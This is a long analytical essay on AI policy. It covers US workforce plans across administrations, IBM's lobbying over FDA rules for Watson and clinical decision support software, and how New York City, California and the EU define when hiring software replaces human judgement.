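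The labour chapter relies on training and data. Agencies were to make AI skills a priority in existing education and workforce funds. The Treasury was to clarify that employers can often pay for AI courses tax-free, which officials said would help preserve jobs. Statistical agencies were to analyse AI's effect on hiring, displacement and wages, and a new research hub at the Labor Department would publish regular findings. Officials commissioned this research even though they stated in the same document that AI would not replace Americans' work. The plan created no new laws or mandates, as Workplace Privacy Report's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* (2025) points out.

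Lawyers criticised the officials for leaving worker protections out of the plan. *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the plan, unlike Biden's approach, does not address discrimination, pay or other legal problems that can arise when employers use AI. Existing employment law still applies to those employers, so the omission took away no legal right. But the officials also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit funding where those rules might make the money less effective. A state that wanted stricter protections for its workers could therefore lose funding, although the officials said they would not interfere with "prudent laws".

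Keith Sonderling, the deputy labor secretary, argued in *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce* that the greatest challenge would probably be the speed of change, not job loss. Because nobody can be sure how AI's abilities will develop, he wanted a system that constantly collects evidence, tries out new kinds of training and adjusts. The Labor Department listed AI literacy, apprenticeships and rapid retraining among the department's tasks in a news release on the plan.

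Sonderling's argument is sound as long as there are vacancies to train people for. A course in AI tools may get a claims clerk a job at another insurer, but it won't help much if every insurer needs fewer clerks. Obama's advisers had proposed wage insurance alongside training, citing research on displaced workers who, a decade after losing their jobs, still earned at least 10 per cent less than before. Uncertainty about AI's effect on jobs can also justify doing more. *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026) reports that the workforce specialist Rachel Lipson called for policies to help early-career workers even if that effect proves limited.

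| | Obama's advisers, 2016 | Biden's order and principles, 2023–24 | Trump's plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Six times the budget | Employers should retrain staff | Priority in existing funds, tax-free courses, rapid retraining |
| Data | Results of training programmes | Studies of AI's effect on jobs | Agency studies and a research hub |
| Notice | None | Voluntary notice that AI is in use | None |
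| Income support | Wage insurance, stronger unemployment insurance | Review of existing programmes | None |
| Limits on employers | More bargaining power, possible rules on hiring software | Voluntary principles | None |

### From the plan to December 2026

The training came quickly, much of it as company pledges. The White House's *Major Organizations Commit to Supporting AI Education* (2025) lists a pledge by IBM to teach AI and related skills to 2 million people by 2028. In 2026 the Labor Department and the National Science Foundation agreed to collaborate on a programme to spread AI training and tools. Digital Watch's *US agencies launch national AI workforce initiative* gives its proposed budget as up to $224 million for as many as 56 state and territorial hubs, or about $4 million each. Obama's advisers had wanted an extra $15 billion a year, but for retraining individuals, which costs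 far more than giving people advice and access to tools.

The government was slower to produce evidence on jobs. Sonderling had promised the research hub, which the department named the AI Workforce Hub, for January 2026. In late April an official still expected to open it in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). The same official repeated that estimate in June. In July the Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page listed 41 founding partners but no findings.

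The hub's partners, which have promised to share data with the government, include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the consultancy Accenture and Walmart, the largest private employer in the United States. None of the partners is a trade union. The department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, told CDO Magazine's *Labor Department to Launch AI Workforce Hub With New Economic Data Insights* (2026) that many of these companies had never shared such data before. The data could be valuable because a jobs site like Indeed or a payroll company like UKG can detect a fall in hiring before official surveys show it. But the companies choose what to share, and several sell the products whose effects the hub is supposed to measure.

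In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they had left unfilled. Counting unfilled posts would identify companies that shrink by not hiring. The bill would not prevent or delay layoffs, or compensate people who lost their jobs.

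New York had already tried a simpler version. Since March 2025 the state's form for announcing mass layoffs has included a box for employers to tick if automation or AI was a cause. Press reports during the first year found that employers were leaving it blank. AI may have caused none of those layoffs, but employers also have little reason to volunteer the information, so the blank boxes don't show whether it did.

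Other states regulated how employers use AI to manage workers, but not how many workers they employ. Since January 2026 Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing, and has banned uses that discriminate. California legislators passed a bill to keep a person involved in decisions to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it in October 2025 as too broad. What such laws cover also depends on how legislators define an automated decision, and some definitions exclude software that only assists a manager.

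The agreement that Trump signed with six AI companies on 29 September 2026 has no reported terms on jobs. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for four layers of controls and auditing, with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes a voluntary agreement on controls, audits and boards. The deadlines that Reuters reported in December concern safety teams, auditors and internal controls. A response to safety failures need not cover employment, but the companies could have promised notice of layoffs and did not. Four of the six (Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) are partners in the AI Workforce Hub, where they have promised data.

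By then the hopeful forecast had also appeared in international diplomacy. In the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), from a meeting in North Carolina that September, member governments expected AI to raise demand for new skills and create "high-quality jobs".

### A German comparison

Germany's labour ministry published a white paper, "Work 4.0", in November 2016, a month before the Obama report. LSE's *How to shape the future of work* describes the 18 months of discussion behind it among trade unions, employers' organisations, academics and the public. The ministry, under the Social Democrat Andrea Nahles, chose the name to link its work to "Industry 4.0", an existing German campaign for digital manufacturing. Policy-makers increasingly agreed that changes in work would mean changes to the welfare state.

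Germany, like the United States, paid for retraining. In 2021 its parliament also gave works councils, which employees elect to represent them inside a company, the right to bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense when they have to assess AI. Since 1972, the law had already given the councils a say over equipment that can monitor staff. Most US workplaces have no equivalent of these councils, and no US administration in this period created one.

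### What the policy papers recommended

In *Constructing the 'Future of Work'*, Schlögl, Weiss and Prainsack (2021) studied how organisations that advise on policy described the problem. They collected 195 English-language documents published between 2013 and 2018 by government agencies, international organisations, think tanks and consulting firms. They then labelled the problems, ways of framing them and remedies in each text, a method called qualitative coding.

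In the dominant story, technology causes the trouble in the labour market, and individuals are mainly responsible for dealing with it by "upskilling". The story varied by type of organisation. Willems, Hotan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI*, draw on the study to argue that such descriptions help to bring about the future they describe. If governments treat technology as unstoppable, all they can do is run training courses. Willems and colleagues object only to treating these courses as the sole solution.

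The study is good evidence of what these organisations recommended before generative AI. It's weaker evidence about the augmentation narrative, because people can recommend training whether they expect AI to replace workers or augment them. A clerk would need to learn another trade in the first case and the software in the second. The dominant story also began with a threat from technology, so alarm may have prompted much of the advice on upskilling. A count of recommendations can't show that any government followed them.

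### Other explanations

American governments responded to automation with training long before anyone promised that AI would augment workers. Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act in 1962, partly to retrain people who had lost their jobs to machines. It never enacted the guaranteed minimum income that President Johnson's commission on automation later recommended. The retraining pilots in the 2025 plan rely on laws from 1965 and 2014. This older habit explains the choice of training better than the augmentation claim does, and it also fits the repeated failure to provide income support.

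Party politics explains some of what changed from one administration to the next. Obama's advisers and Mnuchin spoke three months apart and had much the same evidence, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether the government needed to act. Trump also revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. But the issue doesn't divide neatly by party. A Republican senator co-wrote the bill on reporting layoffs, and a Democratic governor vetoed limits on automated management. Both parties support worker training. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) lists areas, including education, where the 2025 plan overlaps with a House report that a Democrat co-led.

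The evidence of job losses was also thin. US unemployment was about 4.5 per cent when Mnuchin gave his interview, and the best-known estimates of jobs at risk differed by a factor of five. A government might reasonably wait for better evidence before it restricted employers or paid for a new benefit. But thin evidence was a poor reason to delay collecting data, because the Obama report had already made the need for it obvious. Nor can it fully explain the policy, because Obama's advisers had no better evidence than Mnuchin and still proposed wage insurance.

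The augmentation narrative therefore had a smaller role than its prominence in the documents suggests. Obama's advisers used it alongside a long list of protections and Trump's used it alongside almost none, so it didn't dictate the policy. It may still have made some omissions easier to defend. *Envisioning the Future of Work* (Spencer, 2026) argues that ideas about work influence how governments respond to new technology. An official who expects AI to complement people's work has less reason to ask what they will live on if it doesn't. The 2025 plan offers retraining to people who lose their jobs to AI, but proposes no new money for their rent while they take the course.

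## How did IBM's case for Watson shape the rules for medical software?

In December 2016, President Obama's advisers cited IBM's Watson as an example of augmentation. The same month, Obama signed a law that removed some software of this kind from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews the safety of medicines and medical devices. The exemption covers only software that supports a health professional's judgement rather than replacing it. IBM had been urging Congress to make that distinction for three years.

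IBM built Watson as a question-answering system for the quiz show Jeopardy!, where it beat two former champions in 2011. IBM then tried to turn it into a doctor's assistant that would search journals, textbooks and patient records and return a list of possible diagnoses or a ranking of treatments. MPR News' *IBM hopes its Watson will become doctor's sidekick* (2012) reports that Martin Kohn, IBM's chief medical scientist, told hospital staff that Watson would help them make better decisions and would not make decisions for them. The next year, when IBM presented two new medical projects, eWeek's *IBM Research Shows Off Two New Watson-Related Medical Projects* quoted a statement by Eric Brown, IBM's research director for Watson, that doctors would want to know which sources Watson had consulted and what logic it had applied.

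### "Not a medical device"

US law defines a medical device as almost anything intended for diagnosing or treating disease that does not work mainly by chemical action, so software can be a device. The FDA sorts devices by risk, as its head of devices, Jeffrey Shuren, explained to a House subcommittee in November 2013. About half of all devices are low-risk and go on sale without review. The FDA compares moderate-risk devices with similar products already on the market. Only makers of the riskiest devices have to present studies showing that their products are safe and effective.

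IBM argued that Watson was not a medical device and so needed no clinical trials, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM lobbies Congress to ease FDA regulations on Watson*. But most devices don't need trials either, so regulating Watson as a device would not necessarily have meant years of testing. A product that only helps a professional can also be a device, and the FDA regulates stethoscopes, for example.

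IBM had better arguments about software in general. Zachary Lemnios, its vice president for research strategy, told the same subcommittee that the rules dated from a time when products were physical, built in one place and seldom modified. He also said that primary care doctors had 10 to 19 minutes with each patient, that about 15 per cent of diagnoses were inaccurate or incomplete, and that medical information was doubling every five years. If a tool could catch some of those errors, a slow review would harm the patients who went without the tool.

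Lemnios wanted Congress to clarify the status of clinical decision support, software that helps clinicians decide on a patient's care. One congressman asked whether the FDA would regulate Watson as a device. Lemnios declined to discuss Watson as a product but said the law should distinguish software for clinicians from software for patients, and software that supports a decision from software that makes one. The exchange is in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Examining Federal Regulation of Mobile Medical Apps and Other Health Software* (2014).

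The subcommittee was considering the SOFTWARE Act, which Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had introduced that October with colleagues from both parties. Center for Connected Health Policy's *HR 3303* (2021) sets out its three categories:

- *Medical software* directly changes the body, or recommends treatment to consumers without a health professional. The FDA would go on regulating it.
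- *Clinical software* analyses patients' data and may recommend treatment, but its makers market it only to health care providers. It would be exempt.
- *Health software* handles tasks such as administration and data storage. It would be exempt too.

The bill's sponsors encouraged Congress and the president to design lighter rules for exempt products, but the bill did not require anyone to write them. It also did not require that doctors be able to see why the software had recommended a treatment.

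Shuren told the subcommittee that the bill was unnecessary and would stop the FDA from regulating computer-assisted diagnosis. He also volunteered that WatsonPaths, an IBM project, was among the things "we are not touching". This did not reassure the bill's supporters, because the FDA could change its mind. Joseph Pitts, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, complained about the agency's guidance, saying, "What stands today could change tomorrow."

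### Lobbying from 2013 to 2016

Other companies joined IBM in supporting the legislation. McKesson, a drug distributor that also sold software to hospitals, testified for the bill and had worked on proposals with more than 100 hospital, physician and patient organisations. In February 2016 IBM, McKesson, the medical-records company athenahealth and others wrote to the leaders of the Senate health committee to support a similar Senate bill, as Healthcare Innovation's *Healthcare Companies Push for Passage of MEDTECH Act* (2016) reports. The industry did not agree on everything, though. Bradley Merrill Thompson, who headed a coalition on clinical decision support, sent the House committee two long critiques of the SOFTWARE Act, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Article*.

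In January 2015 the committee put a heavily reworded version of the SOFTWARE Act into its draft of the 21st Century Cures Act, a large bill meant to speed up new treatments. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Watson would have counted as "health software" under that draft and escaped regulation altogether.

IBM spent $26.4 million on lobbying between 2013 and June 2017, according to an investigation by the health news site STAT, reported in Fierce Healthcare (2017). IBM replied that only a fraction of the money went on health software. Fierce Biotech's *How should IBM's Jeopardy-winning Watson be regulated?* had earlier put the cost of keeping regulators away from Watson at $5 million in a single year. That was probably IBM's total lobbying spending, since $26.4 million over four and a half years averages about $5.9 million a year. US disclosure rules don't require companies to break down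 their lobbying spending by subject, so outsiders can't work out Watson's share.

What IBM asked for is easier to establish, and one can compare it with what Congress passed.

### The four tests

Section 3060 of the Cures Act removes five kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. Four of them are routine, such as billing systems and fitness apps. The fifth is clinical decision support, which is exempt if it meets four tests that the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out:

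1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that its maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on it.

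The first two tests concern the input data. A company can largely meet the third by selling only to professionals and offering them options. The fourth matters most because it is the only one about whether the professional is in a position to disagree. It is also the one the SOFTWARE Act lacked. IBM had told doctors that they would make the decisions, and section 3060 requires a company that wants the exemption to give them the means to do so.

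The fourth test still depends on what the maker intends and discloses. If a tired doctor accepts every recommendation unread, the software stays exempt.

Weeks after the signing, the lawyers Shapiro and Newberger (2017) asked in *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation of Stand Alone Software Products* what a company would have to show doctors if its software based its recommendations on masses of hospital records rather than published guidelines. They also pointed out that decision support can pass the best doctors' knowledge on to others, who are likely to rely on it more heavily. The software would then come closest to replacing judgement where it was most useful.

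Congress let the FDA bring a product back under regulation if the agency finds that serious harm is reasonably likely. The FDA must first publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment.

### Two lists of treatments

The FDA's guidance describes two products that work in nearly the same way. Each takes a patient's diagnosis and demographic details from the medical record, searches a database of clinical studies, and gives a professional a prioritised list of authorised treatments. The FDA regulates the product for depression treatments as a device but exempts the one for cancer drugs.

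| Test | Cancer-drug list | Depression-treatment list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Uses medical information | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Recommends options to a professional | Pass | Pass |
| 4. Professional can review the basis | Pass: supplies the full study reports, the studies closest to the patient's case, and the drugs' warnings | Fail: leaves out the full reports, and does not identify the closest studies or supply the warnings |
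| Result | Exempt | Regulated |

The maker of the depression software could escape regulation by adding the missing documents, without changing any of the software's recommendations. Choosing the wrong cancer drug can be fatal, but the maker of the cancer software does not have to show the FDA that patients do better on the drug the software ranks first.

In effect, Congress moved the job of checking from the FDA to the doctor. In its example, the FDA assumes that the doctor has "sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. Lemnios had argued that doctors should have the software because appointments are short, but short appointments also give reason to doubt that many doctors will read the research behind each suggestion.

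An alarm that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, fails the third and fourth tests. It gives a specific diagnosis and requires a decision before anyone has time to review the reasons for the warning. The FDA therefore regulates it, even though a nurse or doctor still decides what to do.

### How the FDA's reading changed

The FDA has interpreted the tests in a series of guidance documents, which don't bind companies but show which products the agency will pursue. The first draft, FDA's *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), came out a year after the law and covered tools for patients as well as professionals. The agency revised it in 2019. According to the law firm Covington, under the early drafts the agency would not have pursued some patient tools even though they counted as devices.

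The final version of September 2022 dropped that leniency. The FDA now read the third test to mean that exempt software had to offer a list of options. Software that gave one specific answer was a device, and so was software meant for urgent decisions. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* warned clients that the FDA would now oversee many products it had previously treated as exempt. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) objected that the FDA had added conditions to the third test that Congress never wrote. Both law firms have clients in the industry, but King & Spalding's objection had merit. If only one drug suited a patient, a company seemed to need to show a second, worse option to stay exempt.

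In January 2026 the FDA loosened its position, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the change as a cut in unnecessary regulation. The agency will not enforce the device rules on software that recommends a single option, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other tests. Its example is software that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA now treats some risk scores the same way, including software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but it still regulates a version that predicts an event within 24 hours. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), say in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the 24-hour version fails the fourth test.

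The FDA still holds that software giving a single recommendation fails the third test and is therefore a device, but it has chosen not to act. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* overstates the change when it describes such software as now able to fall outside the definition of a device. In 2013 companies wanted a statute so that they would not depend on the agency's discretion, but they still depend on it for single recommendations. Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how developers should judge whether only one option is appropriate.

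The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, from the third test to the fourth. It describes two kinds of error, following bad advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. Because the bias gets worse when people have little time, software for urgent decisions remains regulated. Cooley objects that the FDA supports its discussion with a single aerospace paper from 2004. One paper is thin support, but its age doesn't show that people now check machines more carefully.

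I would worry more about the decisions that aren't urgent.

Doctors can rely too heavily on a single recommendation even when they have plenty of time, because nothing on the screen prompts them to consider an alternative. The FDA's main safeguard is that doctors can look up the reasons for a recommendation, but automation bias makes them less likely to do so.

Covington points out that the 2026 guidance also does not settle how the tests apply to chatbots that doctors consult. The fourth test is hard to apply to a language model, because the model can cite studies that support its answer without having used them to reach it.

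### What became of Watson

Watson's record in medicine was poor. In 2017 a STAT investigation, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that Watson for Oncology, the version that recommended cancer treatments, fell far short of what IBM had promised. IBM replied that Watson was on an upward trajectory, although revenue had just fallen in the division built around it. The same year, news broke that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had shelved its Watson project after spending about $62 million on it. In 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations for hypothetical patients. IBM sold most of its health data business to an investment firm in 2022.

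The figures IBM's chief executive quoted at Davos measured how often Watson agreed with a panel of specialists, which doesn't show whether patients fared better. An FDA review might have exposed this lack of evidence earlier. But the MD Anderson project began years before section 3060 became law, so the exemption can't explain the project's failure, and hospitals found Watson's weaknesses without the agency's help.

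### What IBM won

IBM got the distinction Lemnios had asked for, between advising a professional and deciding for one, written permanently into the statute. A company whose software meets the four tests can sell it without asking the FDA. Shuren's remark about WatsonPaths suggests that IBM already had much of this freedom in practice. But Shapiro and Newberger point out that in 2015 the agency had classed mobile apps as devices if they gave diagnoses or treatment recommendations for particular patients. IBM therefore had some reason to want the freedom in law.

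IBM did not get the blanket exemption proposed in the 2015 draft. The FDA continued to regulate software that analyses medical images, which mattered to IBM because it had paid about $1 billion in 2015 for Merge Healthcare, a medical-imaging company, so that Watson could learn to read scans. The fourth test also limited IBM, but only mildly, since its research director had said that doctors would want to see Watson's sources and logic. IBM kept lobbying after the law passed, and in 2017 it had eight employees registered to work on the rules for decision support.

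It is harder to judge how much IBM shaped section 3060. Members of both parties sponsored the bills, McKesson and others wanted much the same thing, and the FDA was already leaving low-risk software alone. IBM's testimony closely matches the final law in separating software that supports a decision from software that makes one, but McKesson's witness made a similar distinction at the same hearing. By the time the FDA loosened its interpretation of the law in 2026, IBM had sold the business, and the makers of newer tools benefited.

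## Why do some AI laws apply only when software replaces human judgement?

Legislators often treat human judgement as a safeguard, so they regulate software more strictly when it decides without a person. Congress relied on this idea when it exempted some medical software from FDA review, and regulators have also applied it to hiring. Many employers sort applications with automated decision tools, which score, rank or make decisions about people. New York City, California and the European Union all regulate these tools, but they draw the line between assisting and replacing a person differently.

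Suppose an employer has 400 applicants for one job. Software scores all of them, and a recruiter reads the top 40 applications and chooses whom to interview. The employer can truthfully say that a person picks every interviewee, but nobody reads the other 360 applications.

Lawmakers made this distinction long before the current wave of AI. In 1995 the EU told its member states to protect people from important decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and companies could avoid that rule by having an employee approve the result. The EU's highest court made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to make a loan.

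### New York City's three-part test

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. It requires employers that use certain hiring or promotion software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

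The council applied the law to software whose scores or recommendations "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", in the wording that Seyfarth (2022), an employers' law firm, quotes in a letter to the city. Software that only helps a recruiter could therefore fall under the law, if it helps enough. The council left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a city agency. In the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the phrase covers only three situations:

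1. The employer relies solely on the software's output and considers nothing else.
2. The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

The weighting test produces odd results. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a civil rights group, pointed out that a tool with 40 per cent of the weight could escape the law if another factor counted for as much, while a tool with 15 per cent could be covered if every other factor counted for less. An employer could also escape the law by using two tools with half the weight each. Together they would decide the whole outcome, but neither would outweigh the other. The group wanted the city to cover any tool whose output was an important or significant factor in a decision, but the city declined.

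The 400-applicant tool, as described, needs an audit because the score alone eliminated 360 people. In a similar example in the department's rule, an employer needs an audit for software that screens résumés early on, even though the software does not make the final choice.

For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

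Suppose 200 of the applicants are men and 200 are women, and the top 40 consists of 24 men and 16 women. The selection rates are 12 and 8 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 8/12, or about 0.67. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but does not forbid it to keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

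The employer could avoid the audit by changing how the recruiter works. If the recruiter skims all 400 applications, gives the score the same weight as experience and qualifications, and never uses it to overrule their own conclusions, the tool falls outside all three situations. The software is the same, and the recruiter may still pick mostly the people it ranked highest.

### Who wanted the New York test narrower

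The department's first draft, from September 2022, also covered software that an employer used to "modify" a conclusion. BSA, a trade group for software companies including IBM, Microsoft and Workday, which sells personnel software, objected in its *Comments on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's Proposed Rules* (2022). It asked the city to delete "or modify", arguing that the council had set "a relatively high threshold" and that software that merely contributed to a decision should not count. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) wanted to remove the whole third situation, or at least the same two words.

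The final rule covers only software that overrules human judgement. The order of events doesn't show that the lobbying caused the change, because the department was also hearing from critics on the other side and said only that it had revised the definition to give it "greater focus". The business groups also lost several arguments. The city rejected the Chamber's request to exempt software that searches résumés for skills, and both groups' request that employers publish a general statement on bias instead of figures for each demographic group. BSA had welcomed a draft that let some of a company's own staff act as auditors, but the final rule bars them.

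Most of the narrowing came before these comments. The department's first draft already required the software to be the sole or heaviest factor, or to change a conclusion. Companies may have spoken to officials before that draft, and critics suspected that they had influenced the law from the start. In Government Technology, Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the version the council passed "obscenely watered down", because an earlier bill would have required audits for every kind of unlawful discrimination. Schwarz, of the New York Civil Liberties Union, told the same outlet that vendors had lobbied for weak rules in New York and California.

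At a public hearing in January 2023, seven of the ten speakers said that the department had interpreted the law too narrowly, according to HR Brew's *NYC's bill to regulate automated hiring software faces challenges*. Selvena Brooks-Powers, a council member who had voted for the law, told the department that "human decision-making always has some role to play in the hiring process". The research institute Data & Society makes the same objection in more detail in *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. Most hiring software sorts and scores applicants before people make the final choice, so the institute suspected that the rule would leave most job seekers scored by algorithms unprotected.

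That may go too far, since the rule does cover software that rejects applicants before anyone reads their applications. But Data & Society was right that protection under the rule depends on how an employer organises its hiring. The law firm Fisher Phillips tells employers that Local Law 144 does not apply if human managers play the predominant part in the decision. It also reports that state legislators have proposed bills to close that gap.

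### Eighteen audits

The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for the required audits and notices to applicants. They found audits at 18 employers, or about 5 per cent, and notices at 13.

The low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might:

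- use no such software
- not know about the law
- have decided that its software falls outside the law
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit that it chose not to publish
- have posted the audit somewhere hard to find

An employer can also email the notice to applicants, so a visitor to its website won't find it. Researchers can therefore count the employers that complied but not the ones that broke the law, which is where *Null Compliance* gets its title. This is partly because of the three-part test. Two employers can use identical software and only one may need an audit, depending on how much weight each gives the result, and outsiders can't see that weight.

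The study covered only the law's first months, so its 5 per cent figure may not describe employers' behaviour now. But time alone would not remove employers' reasons to stay silent. The maximum fine was $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a published audit could give applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit that might cost far more. Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided the law did not apply to them.

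The city was poorly equipped to find out. In June 2025 the department's commissioner told council members that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and had not received a significant number of complaints, according to *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025). The small number of complaints is less reassuring in light of an audit the state comptroller published six months later. Auditors had called the city's 311 helpline to raise problems with hiring software, and operators sent 75 per cent of the test calls to the wrong place, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports.

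City staff had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their software where appropriate. Interviews could help the department learn how much weight a recruiter gives a score, which no published audit would show.

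The city has not widened the law's scope since. In August 2026 the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still listed only the 2021 law and the 2023 rule. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has more staff and a bigger budget. WilmerHale's client alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Stricter enforcement will catch employers that hide a bad audit, but not those that give the score too little weight for the law to apply.

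### California's definition of human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, started with a much wider definition than New York's. Its first draft, in December 2023, covered technology that makes a decision or helps a person make one. In its formal proposal of November 2024, the agency limited technology that helps a person decide to tools that "substantially facilitate" the decision, meaning that their output is a key factor in it. Under that version, a recruiter who relied mainly on a score would have been using regulated technology.

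Business groups said this would cover a lot of ordinary software. Alastair Mactaggart, an agency board member who had financed the campaign for California's privacy law, supported them and voted against advancing the proposal. In April 2025 Governor Newsom also urged the agency to stay within its mandate.

The next month the agency dropped "facilitate". The final regulations, which the state approved in September 2025, cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The agency set three conditions for that involvement. The reviewer must:

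- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output along with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision

This test is better than New York's because it depends on what the reviewer can do rather than how much weight the score gets. A manager who clicks "approve" without reading anything fails it, and so does a junior employee with no power to depart from the ranking. But a reviewer can meet all three conditions and still agree with the software every time. The agency set no minimum review time and does not require a business to show that its reviewers ever disagree with the software.

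Privacy and labour groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected to the change. They argued that the narrower definition would let companies escape the rules by adding a person to the process. A company decides for itself whether its reviewers qualify, so an applicant who receives no notice can't tell whether a person properly considered the application.

An industry association says that the agency adopted its suggestions. A trade body has reason to exaggerate its influence to its paying members, but the text did move in the direction that business wanted. The evidence of influence is stronger here than in New York, because the agency deleted a whole category of software, while the New York change was two words. How much the association contributed is unclear, since the governor and a member of the agency's own board were also pressing for narrower rules.

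The 400-applicant tool falls under California's rules because nobody reviewed the 360 rejected applications. An employer covered by the privacy law would have to tell applicants about the tool before using it and explain on request how it reached a result. The employer would normally also have to let them opt out, but could refuse if it used the tool only to assess their ability to do the job and the tool worked without unlawful discrimination. Companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

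If the recruiter instead opened all 400 applications, with the score beside each one, the employer could avoid those duties. At one minute each, this would take six hours and forty minutes. Whether a minute is long enough to "analyse" an application depends on how the agency enforces the rule.

California's Civil Rights Council has taken a broader approach than the state's privacy agency. Its employment rules, which took effect in October 2025, cover any computational tool that makes a decision or helps a person make one, according to Cooley (2025). An employer that has a recruiter read everything could therefore avoid the privacy agency's notice and opt-out duties but still be liable under the council's rules for any discrimination the tool caused. The different definitions may be justified because the privacy rules give applicants rights in advance, while the civil rights rules apply longstanding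 discrimination law to new tools.

### The European Union's four exemptions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, first classifies an AI system by its purpose. An annex lists high-risk purposes, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it and tell applicants about it.

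In the European Commission's original proposal of 2021, every system with a listed purpose was high-risk. Member governments and the European Parliament both wanted a way out for software with little influence on decisions, and negotiators wrote it into Article 6(3). A system with a listed purpose is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes having no material influence on the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

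| The system's intended role | Example |
|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Finding duplicate applications |
| Improves the result of work a person has already completed | Polishing the language of a finished letter |
| Detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Flagging a teacher whose marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern |
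| Prepares for an assessment | Translating documents that an official will then assess |

Developers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify. They must document the assessment and register the system, but they don't need permission.

In September 2023, 118 civil society organisations called on negotiators to remove the loophole and return to the Commission's original approach. They objected that a company would decide whether the law applied to it, and would have a financial reason to decide that it did not. The next month, Parliament's legal service also criticised the planned exemptions, partly because they left too much to developers' judgement.

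The negotiators kept the exemptions but added that a system with a listed purpose is always high-risk if it profiles people. EU law defines profiling as using automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for example to predict performance at work. The 400-applicant tool does this when it scores candidates, so its developer can't use any of the four exemptions. Software that only puts 400 CVs into the same format might qualify for one.

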